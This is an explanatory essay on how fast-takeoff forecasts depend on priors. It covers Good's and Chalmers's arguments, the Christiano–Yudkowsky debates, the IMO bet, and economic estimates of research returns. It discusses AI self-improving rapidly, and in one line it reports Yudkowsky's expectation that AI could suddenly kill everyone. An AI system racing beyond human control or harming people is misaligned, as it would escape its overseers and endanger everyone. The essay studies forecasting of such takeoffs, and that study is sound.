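# How Far Fast-Takeoff Forecasts Depend on Prior Assumptions About Recursive Self-Improvement

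## Fast takeoff, self-improvement and what it means to depend on a prior

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems contribute to research that produces more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round of research. This process can be fast or slow. A fast takeoff is a period of about a year or less in which AI advances as much as it would in several years at the recent pace. Some forecasters expect self-improvement to cause a fast takeoff soon after AI takes over most AI research. Critics answer that nobody has observed such a period, so the forecasts rest on models whose results mostly reflect the assumptions people put into them.

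AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan and colleagues think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. They are more cautious about what would happen next, and call the evidence on that preliminary.

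### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

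Good's "unquestionably" is too strong because his conclusion depends on a further assumption, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010) identifies in *The Singularity*. In Chalmers's version of the argument, each machine designs a successor significantly more intelligent than itself. This argument depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But in Chalmers's own illustration of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then keeps increasing, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both cases are recursive self-improvement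 and are compatible with Good's premises.

In the current version of the argument, the number of workers matters as much as their brilliance. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. Older technologies have loops too, since better chips run better chip-design software. If AI is different, it is because of how much of the research it comes to do. Several things slow this loop. Easy discoveries run out, extra researchers duplicate one another's work, experiments need scarce computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a long training run takes months no matter who supervises it.

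Economists use one number, the returns to research effort, to weigh a growing workforce against the increasing difficulty of discoveries, with a threshold at 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a similar threshold for a wider family of feedback loops. Progress fizzles out if the combined feedback is below the threshold, continues at a steady exponential rate if it is exactly at the threshold, and accelerates without outside help if it is above. They add that the strength of the feedback can change along the way, so an acceleration may not last.

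Good's argument also leaves open how long each better machine takes to build, whether a week or a decade. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which he illustrates with a 1996 calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the designers experience it, and the designers run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Either explosion could occur without the other. Getting from "machines will improve machines" to "within a year" requires a further assumption about how long each round of improvement takes.

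### What counts as fast

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, found it used for any feedback at all, for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and for fully autonomous growth. This report follows the philosopher Ord (2026), who uses the term broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, even for gains that quickly fizzle out.

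The meaning of "fast" has also shifted. According to the research group AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reserved "fast takeoff" for a transition lasting minutes to days, and called one lasting months or years "moderate". Most of what people now call fast would have been moderate to Bostrom. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling.

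| Definition | What has to happen | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one in minutes to days | Influence on the world |
| Compressed progress, as in Chan and colleagues | Advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less | AI capabilities |
| Christiano's economic test | World output doubles in one year before any four-year doubling is complete | World output |
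| Self-sustaining acceleration, as in Cunningham and colleagues | AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs | The growth rate of AI capabilities |
| Intelligence explosion in the strict sense, also in Cunningham and colleagues | Capabilities go to infinity in finite time | The mathematics of a model |

The last row describes a property of equations. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity; they expect the model to stop matching reality before then. But "intelligence explosion" is also Chan and colleagues' term for compressed progress, so two papers can disagree about whether an explosion is possible while agreeing about what will happen.

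A person can consistently accept one row and reject another. For example, someone might expect five years of AI progress in one year but think that businesses adopt new tools slowly and that factories take time to build. World output might then grow by only a few per cent that year. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve quickly at the narrow skills that are valuable in AI research without improving as much at the broad range of work that makes up an economy. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a forum essay, objects to any use of output as a proxy for takeoff speed.

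The economic test can also classify a takeoff as fast when AI output grows at a constant rate. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is AI output plus human output. A reply in the discussion of the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers the case in which AI output triples every year. The economy doubles in one year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the economy almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth covers the shortfall. The takeoff is therefore slow, though only just. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is an eighth of human output. AI has added little to economic growth before then, so the takeoff is fast.

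Self-sustaining acceleration can be slow. If capabilities grew by 50% in one year and by 55% in a year five years later, with outside inputs fixed, that would qualify, but few people would call it a takeoff. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion in their sense, which leaves open how much more an explosion needs. Compressed progress is also possible without self-sustaining acceleration, if a company buys computing power fast enough.

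The choice of definition affects how unusual a fast takeoff seems at the outset. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for doublings that did not follow a doubling over an interval four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another that most likely fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By Christiano's test, a fast takeoff would therefore have perhaps two precedents.

### Two forecasters and one piece of evidence

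A prior is what a forecaster assumes before seeing the evidence in question. In the simplest case it is a probability, and Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how degrees of belief should respond to evidence, supplies the rule for revising it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains the rule, a person drops every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up the rest in proportion. For a yes-or-no question this comes to a multiplication:

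odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no.

Suppose a sceptic gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance and a believer gives it 80%, which are odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1. Both then see a result that is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic's odds become 2 to 4, or 33%, and the believer's become 8 to 1, or 89%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same fact, but the gap between them has shrunk only from 60 percentage points to 56, and the sceptic still thinks an explosion is unlikely. If the result had been twenty times as likely with an explosion coming as without one, the sceptic would have moved to 83% and the believer to 99%. The believer's odds are sixteen times the sceptic's in every case, but strong evidence moves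 both so close to certainty that this ratio stops mattering for most purposes.

A conclusion is prior-dependent when it changes greatly between priors that informed people hold, because the available evidence is too weak to bring them together. The conclusion that an explosion is more likely than not is prior-dependent after the twofold evidence but not after the twentyfold evidence. An uninformed person who began at one in a billion would still disagree, but the definition excludes such priors. The definition applies to each conclusion separately. Even after the twentyfold evidence, the sceptic gives a 17% chance to no explosion and the believer about 1%, so someone who needs that number, perhaps an insurer, still has a prior-dependent answer. A conclusion can also stop being prior-dependent as evidence accumulates, since between four and five independent twofold results are as strong as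 one twentyfold result.

Uncertainty is different from dependence on a prior. Everyone who has tested a fair coin gives 50% to heads on the next toss, whatever they believed beforehand, so the answer is as uncertain as it could be but doesn't depend on anyone's prior. If one forecaster gives an event 2% and another gives it 98%, each feels sure, but the answer depends on which forecaster you ask.

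A forecast can depend on its prior without being biased, or leaning systematically in one direction, and the believer may be right. If the evidence had been twice as likely without an explosion coming, the pair would have moved to 11% and 67%, and the low figure would have depended on its prior as much as the high one. Showing that a forecast of fast takeoff depends on its prior therefore does not show that takeoff will be slow.

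Whether one of the two starting points could be a mistake in itself depends on what makes a prior acceptable. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, and they have not settled it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes subjective Bayesians, who permit any internally coherent prior, and objective Bayesians, who also want freedom from bias and often seek it by spreading belief evenly over the possibilities. The probabilities an even spread gives depend on how the possibilities are listed. An explosion gets one half if the list is "explosion or no explosion", while acceleration gets one third if the list is "fizzle, steady growth or acceleration".

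Statisticians have a routine check for this kind of sensitivity. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) slightly strengthen or weaken the prior and measure how much the conclusion changes. In their example, the prior centres on 0, the data point to 5, and the combined estimate is about 4.3. Doubling the prior's weight lowers the estimate to 3.8, and halving it raises the estimate to 4.6. They attribute such changes either to a conflict between the prior and the data, as in this example, or to data that carry little information. They also caution against adjusting a prior until the check no longer shows sensitivity.

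### Three kinds of prior

The forecasters' 20% and 80% are summaries. Behind each figure lie assumptions of three kinds, and evidence acts on them differently.

The most familiar kind of prior is a range of values for an unknown number. A forecaster accepts an equation for AI progress, does not know the value of one term, and assigns probabilities to the values it might take. Relevant data narrow the range, and the estimates of forecasters who share the equation should converge as data accumulate.

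The choice of equation is harder to correct. In the equation economists usually apply to AI research, growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that other equations allow growth faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, and that when such growth looks like a freak case, this is mostly due to the assumed form of the equation. Two equations can also fit the slow early part of a process about equally well and diverge later, in which case today's data barely favour one over the other (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Forecasters who use different equations will often disagree about how much their evidence is worth, unlike the sceptic and the believer above.

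Dependence on a prior is worse when a forecaster works with one equation and takes it literally. *Essays on Learning and Induction* gives the standard result that Bayesians can be certain that differences in their priors will "wash out" as shared evidence accumulates, provided their priors do not assign zero probability to different events. This forecaster has assigned zero probability to every rival equation, so they can use new data to fit the parameters of their own equation, but no amount of data will lead them to a different one.

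Finally, a forecast depends on the choice of past cases, or reference class. Someone who starts from agriculture and semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort, will begin with a lower expectation of explosive growth than someone who starts from the past million years of human population and output, over which growth itself sped up. More data on semiconductors would improve the estimate for semiconductors, but wouldn't show whether AI research resembles chip research.

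## Which past cases to reason from

When Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in 2008, nobody had data on AI doing AI research, so each argued from a different past case. Hanson, an economist, argued from economic history. As Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected a change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries and nobody can name the moment it happened. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued from human evolution. He expected that once researchers were building human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would take it far beyond human ability in anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

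Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which comparisons are legitimate. Hanson wanted people to test an abstraction on past data before applying it to a future they cannot check. Theories of economic growth had been tested this way, but theories of self-improving minds had not. Yudkowsky answered that self-improvement is a new kind of process, because humans cannot access their own source code or copy themselves to try out changes. He repeated this reason in a September 2021 exchange with Christiano.

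These rules nearly determine the forecast. Under Hanson's rule, an unprecedented process gets little credence because nobody can have tested a theory of it. Under Yudkowsky's rule, growth figures from a world in which human brains stayed the same are weak evidence about a world in which the brains improve. No evidence available in 2008 would have settled which rule to use.

Progress could be gradual in Hanson's sense and still be fast. He thought the first human-level AIs would be software copies of human brains, and Christiano reads Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) as speculating that a few years later AI systems might double their own productivity within weeks. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying. This is evidence against the route Hanson expected, but weaker evidence on whether progress along another route will be gradual.

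### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) tried to move beyond trading analogies. It reviewed most of the past cases that both sides liked to use and concluded that they conflict too much to settle the matter. Yudkowsky proposed arguing instead about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more cognitive work becomes possible when a mind spends its cognitive work on building better minds. Past cases then become evidence about the curve that relates this investment to its results.

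The paper illustrates the difference with Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every year and a half. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected the trend to continue at the same pace even after machines became superintelligent. Yudkowsky asked him whether chip designers who think a million times faster than people would still need a year and a half for the next generation of chips. They would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so if thinking were the only input, they would need about 47 seconds. In practice, as Alexander notes, other inputs would determine how long it took. But the year and a half reflects the speed of human designers as well as the difficulty of making chips, so extending the trend unchanged assumes that the designers stay the same.

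This made the dispute more precise, and economists have since measured returns to research in several fields. But Yudkowsky had no such measurements for AI doing AI research, so he had to estimate his curve from past cases, mainly human evolution. He therefore still had to choose which cases to use as data, much as he would have had to choose a reference class. Alexander complains that someone committed to avoiding analogies should not mention chimpanzees so often.

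### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, whose economic test for takeoff compares four-year and one-year doublings of world output, became the main advocate of the gradual view. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, because doing something slightly worse is easier than doing it well. If that version can already transform the world, the world will be changing fast before the most powerful systems exist, so a slow takeoff in this sense means that AI has large effects sooner.

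Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that there will be AI that is mediocre at improving AI before there is AI that is great at it. He gave a numerical example in another conversation that September, with Cotra and Yudkowsky. In his example, human researchers double the quality of AI every year, while AI working on its own starts out slower and gradually speeds up. AI takes over the work when its pace passes the human pace, so at that point it is also doubling quality about once a year. If it were much faster, it would have taken over earlier. The next doublings might take six months, then three, and so on.

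Three such doublings take ten and a half months, so even in this gradual scenario, about three years of progress happens in less than one. Christiano offered the series for a simplified case in which AI can fully replace human researchers. He thought it more likely that people and AI would work best together for a while, which would smooth the change.

Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops do not behave this way. In a nuclear chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows without limit. A tiny difference in design therefore has a very large effect. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

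After 12 generations, though, the two reactions differ by only about 2%. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, so a reactor runs through thousands of them almost at once, but if a generation of AI takes a month, 12 generations take a year. For a takeoff to be sudden, the feedback must therefore either cross the threshold while generations are very short or jump well above it.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the conversation, stated the disagreement more clearly by asking how long a given AI system would need to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help. For a weak system, the answer is "forever". Yudkowsky expects the answer to drop from "forever" to a short time. Christiano expects it to drop first to a long time and then shrink steadily, perhaps by half each year. Nobody had measured this time for any system, so both men based their expectations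 on the past cases they preferred.

Christiano was less sure of the gradual view than his role in the debate suggests. He gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own economic test, and 10–20% to the more extreme kind Yudkowsky imagined.

### Human evolution

Someone who reasons from human evolution expects a sudden takeoff. Animal brains developed for hundreds of millions of years, and then one lineage acquired language, mathematics and spacecraft. Alexander scales the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the history of AI since 1955, though he calls the comparison forced. On that scale, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. AI at the level of a chimpanzee would add little to world output, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

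Evolution is a relevant case because it is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. It took a limited number of genetic changes to an ape, and the resulting brain let humans build nuclear plants, although nothing in their ancestors' lives had involved one. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in a mind's design can sometimes bring a very wide range of new abilities at once.

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for useful intelligence. Chimpanzees gain little from being better at science or technology, so an easy improvement in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want their systems to be useful and will make easy improvements as soon as they find them.

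He also pointed out that Bayes's rule limits how much this case can prove. Suppose that intelligence improves smoothly whenever something selects for it directly. A jump from apes to humans could still have happened if natural selection had been neglecting useful intelligence. If the prior chance of such neglect was one half, the jump was at least 50% likely even on the smooth view. It cannot have been more than 100% likely on the other view, so the likelihood ratio is at most 2. Yudkowsky answered that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often have low prior probabilities. If the chance of neglect was one in twenty, the ratio could be as high as 20. In the earlier example, a ratio of 2 left the sceptic and the believer far apart, while a ratio of 20 brought them close together. The strength of the evidence from human evolution therefore depends on how likely one thought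 it was that natural selection had neglected useful intelligence.

The biology is also in dispute. In the conversation with Cotra, Christiano attributed most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans to brain size, or to changes that usually come with it. He said brain growth had been accelerating among both primates and birds, which makes the human case look like the end of a long acceleration. Yudkowsky replied that if size were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, since a bigger brain would have been a relatively small burden for them. Cotra said this supports an improvement in brain design at some point between dinosaurs and humans, but not a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require a major innovation at that later stage, which weakens human evolution as a precedent for a sudden jump at the last step.

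### Economic growth

Someone who reasons from economic growth expects AI to appear as a bend in a smooth curve. Alexander remarks that a graph of British output shows no sudden break at the Industrial Revolution. The comparison fits if AI progress, like output, is the sum of many small contributions, because then no single one can move the total very far.

The forecast depends on how much history one includes. Extrapolating from the past century gives growth of a few per cent a year. Over the past ten thousand years, however, growth sped up, and Christiano described AI as another, faster step in that acceleration. A person can therefore reason from past economic growth and still expect explosive growth. Christiano chose his test to describe something faster than any historical precedent. When a commenter pointed to two possible precedents that AI Impacts had found in prehistory, he accepted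 the correction, although he doubted the underlying figures.

Yudkowsky thinks output is a bad guide because it is smooth only through having so many bottlenecks that even a large improvement in one place hardly changes the total. For example, regulators may keep self-driving cars off the road, and planning laws block new houses whether people or machines would build them. In his exchange with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Christiano answered that early growth would come from factories, chips, solar panels and data centres, where regulation matters less, and that some country would probably allow at least part of it.

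If Yudkowsky is right about bottlenecks, people would see steady growth before a sudden takeoff, so steady growth gives little reason to expect a gradual one. A long stretch of ordinary growth while AI became highly capable would be hard for Christiano to explain if Yudkowsky is wrong, because Christiano expects AI's effects to show up in growth.

### Past technologies and their jumps

Christiano's broadest reference class was ordinary technology. He told Yudkowsky that he expected AI to develop like computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars, trains or solar panels, and that Yudkowsky seemed to expect it to develop like nuclear weapons. The first versions of most technologies are poor. The Wright brothers' aeroplane needed a lot of improvement before it mattered, and by then a whole industry was working on aeroplanes. If AI follows this pattern, it will be useful for years before it is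 overwhelming.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same aeroplane, that the last missing part of an invention can account for nearly all of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes first, but none was a powered aeroplane that merely flew 80% slower. He also noted that no cryptocurrency had appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Whether a technology improved suddenly depends on what one measures. The atomic bomb was a sudden change in how much one weapon could destroy. Measured by destruction per dollar, it was less abrupt, because the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. Christiano thought the bomb needed a few more years and tens of billions more dollars to become a significant improvement by that measure. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs look for a measure that produces one. Christiano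 replied that people had examined every case they could find, rather than selecting smooth ones, and that almost none looked like the takeoff Yudkowsky described.

Christiano and colleagues put numbers on one jump, which came around 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors overtook the best human players at the board game Go. Earlier programs had gained roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength. Christiano put DeepMind's strongest system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old pace. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he guessed that the system had arrived about ten years early, about double his first estimate.

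Christiano conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI developed as Go programs did, takeoff would be extremely fast. He expected it to develop differently because hardly anyone had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind, which had far greater resources. When many well-funded groups compete in a field, they have usually already found the easy improvements. A forecaster who accepts this has to decide whether the decisive advance in AI will come from a crowded field or a neglected one.

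In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about a new example, EfficientZero. This AI system learned to play Atari video games with perhaps a quarter as much play as its predecessor needed to reach the same level. Yudkowsky at first thought this might refute Christiano's view. Christiano was not shocked, since the field was small and had made gains of about fourfold and twofold in the two years before. But he agreed that his view assumes that whatever leads to world-changing AI will have more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021. He said that a big AI application would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field.

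Language models now receive far more money and attention than in 2021, so the assumption holds if they lead to the decisive advance. It would fail if a small group found a much better method elsewhere. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made this point in a later conversation among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He did not see why the usual impact of past innovations should affect whether there is an algorithm that does science at a human level with modest computing power. Past innovations are evidence of how often people make such discoveries, but a low frequency is not very reassuring if one discovery is enough.

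### The search for a bet

Cotra remarked that both men seemed to think evolution and the history of technology supported their own views. People in these circles call such exchanges "reference class tennis", and Alexander parodies them with a player who says AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle. The debate moved the median reader in an informal survey from 5 to 7 on a nine-point scale, where 9 meant strong agreement with Yudkowsky. It supplied hardly any new data, so these readers were responding to arguments.

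Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a bet on the near future, which might have supplied some evidence, but they had trouble finding a question. Christiano expected AI to improve steadily, and Yudkowsky's view allowed steady improvement until shortly before the end of the world. They therefore agreed about most of what anyone would observe before then, and nearly every outcome they could name had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

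Christiano and Yudkowsky considered betting on the income from Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. Christiano expected smooth growth. Yudkowsky was willing to bet on jumpier growth, but he worried that competition would keep earnings well below the value the product created. They also considered a bet on world output growing 10% in a year. Yudkowsky said this would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, but that he himself could not win such a bet until the world was ending. He also suggested events that he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano did not expect those either, at least before the dangerous period was over.

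They finally disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano's February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the terms. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. A gold would therefore favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, while a failure would favour Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1. Christiano said a gold might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

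Yudkowsky won. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that Google and OpenAI announced in 2025 that their systems had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Christiano accepted the result. Shortly before the contest, he had written in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in AI mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

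The bet's result is better evidence about how fast AI was improving than about whether it improves in jumps. Christiano had said beforehand that the bet hardly tested his belief in smooth progress, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. The result looks like quick progress without a sudden leap, because Epoch AI found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

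There is now some evidence on other forecasts from the debate. Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones, which would speed up programming considerably long before any takeoff. AI now writes a large share of the code at AI companies, which fits his prediction. But this favours Christiano only a little, since Yudkowsky had also said that a much stronger Codex could appear before any dangerous AI. Yudkowsky suggested that AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in only a month. If today's coding systems count as mediocre self-improvers, the gap is already longer than that. Yudkowsky might deny that they count, and in 2021 he was already questioning how anyone would tell when AI had doubled the speed of AI research. Christiano's main forecast remains untested because world output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one.

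## Returns to research effort

Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment have a close counterpart in economics, the amount of progress that a given increase in research effort produces. Researchers have since applied economists' method of measuring this to AI software. The method produces a single number, r, which is the starting point for most analyses of a software intelligence explosion (self-sustaining acceleration through better software alone, on fixed hardware).

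Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates returns to research effort with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

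Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Every later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, and the toy model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, but the number of researchers doubles each time, so doublings speed up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two and slow down if it grows by more.

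### The equation of AI progress

The general version of this model is an equation that the economist Charles Jones wrote in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

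growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate of software quality by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they partly duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. Doubling software quality divides its growth rate by 2^β, because the easier ideas are gone. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find at a faster rate as the software improves.

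While people do the research, E grows as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if they are equal, it stays constant. Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research effort, so the growth rate rises only if r is above 1.

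The parameter r also describes research by people, so researchers can estimate it before full automation. When research effort grows steadily for long enough, the equation implies that software quality grows r times as fast, so quality doubles r times each time cumulative research effort doubles.

### Seventeen months, or six years

Chan and colleagues use the equation to estimate how quickly progress could speed up. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of the central estimates for three fields of AI in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). This makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

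For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The next doublings take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2.0 months and so on. Progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

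By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Nine doublings would take 40 months at today's pace. Most of the speedup comes late, with almost three years' worth of software progress in the scenario's last twelve months. The equation reaches infinity less than two months after the scenario ends.

Small changes in the inputs greatly change the result. The table shows the result for other input values, with the first doubling always taking 4.5 months.

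| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | The same | 40 months |
| 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 15% longer | 76 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 18% shorter | 21 months |
| 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 6% longer | 52 months |

The first three rows keep β fixed. When r falls from 1.39 to 1, progress no longer accelerates. When r is 0.8, the same improvement takes more than six years, and the ninth doubling takes three times as long as the first. A small change in r has a large effect because it changes the pace of each doubling relative to the previous one, and this compounds over nine doublings.

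The fourth row has the same r as the first but takes four months longer. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. Ho and Whitfill regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They think the data cannot determine λ and β separately, but hope it can determine their ratio. The 17-month figure therefore depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well, even if their ratio is right. The last row uses estimates from computer chess, which come from much better data and give a slowdown.

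The time for nine doublings is also proportional to the length of the first one. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, but Forethought expects progress to jump when AI takes over the research, because companies could run far more AI researchers than they now have human ones. Forethought guesses the doubling time might fall to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, the 17 months in the table fall to less than four, and the 76 months fall to 17.

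A burst of fast progress is therefore possible even if r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought puts today's doubling time at about six months, so the same improvement would take two and a half years at today's pace. By Forethought's rough comparison, it is closer to one year of today's total AI progress, which also comes from more and better hardware. If r were 3 instead, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and the fifth would take less than five days.

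### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r, the returns to research effort, is to divide the growth rate of quality by the growth rate of effort. For example, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research inputs grew by 5.15% a year, which gives an r of 0.27. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared this method with more careful ones and found that it can be badly wrong.

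Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent increases in computing speed, with about 99 Elo points counting as one doubling of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests of proposed changes that Stockfish's developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut of dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

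The shortcut of dividing efficiency growth by growth in testing works only if progress has settled into a steady relationship with effort. According to the fitted equation, the growth in testing could sustain efficiency gains of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so the shortcut made the returns look almost three times as high as they were.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gives more weight to chess than to any other field because chess has the best data. It calls the chess result weak evidence against an explosion, provided that AI research resembles work on chess programs. "Weak" is a fair description because the estimate of 0.83 is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold.

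Erdil and colleagues had much less data on other kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true) and linear programming (a method of optimisation). For each field, their only data on quality was an average growth rate. In computer vision, for example, efficiency had doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. They measured research effort by counting the people who had written relevant papers listed in OpenAlex, a database of research publications.

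One growth rate is not enough to solve an equation with several unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues started from priors and updated them. Their deliberately broad priors for λ and β gave r a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. The update narrowed the interval to between 0.82 and 2.42 for computer vision. This large reduction in uncertainty from a single data point assumes that the equation is correct, which one data point cannot test.

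It also cannot reveal the error that simple division produced in chess. The updated median for vision is 1.44, while simple division gives 1.45. For reinforcement learning, the two figures are 1.58 and 1.66. If simple division exaggerates the returns in vision as much as it did in chess, the true value there is about 0.5. Nobody knows whether it does, because checking would require a record as detailed as the one for Stockfish.

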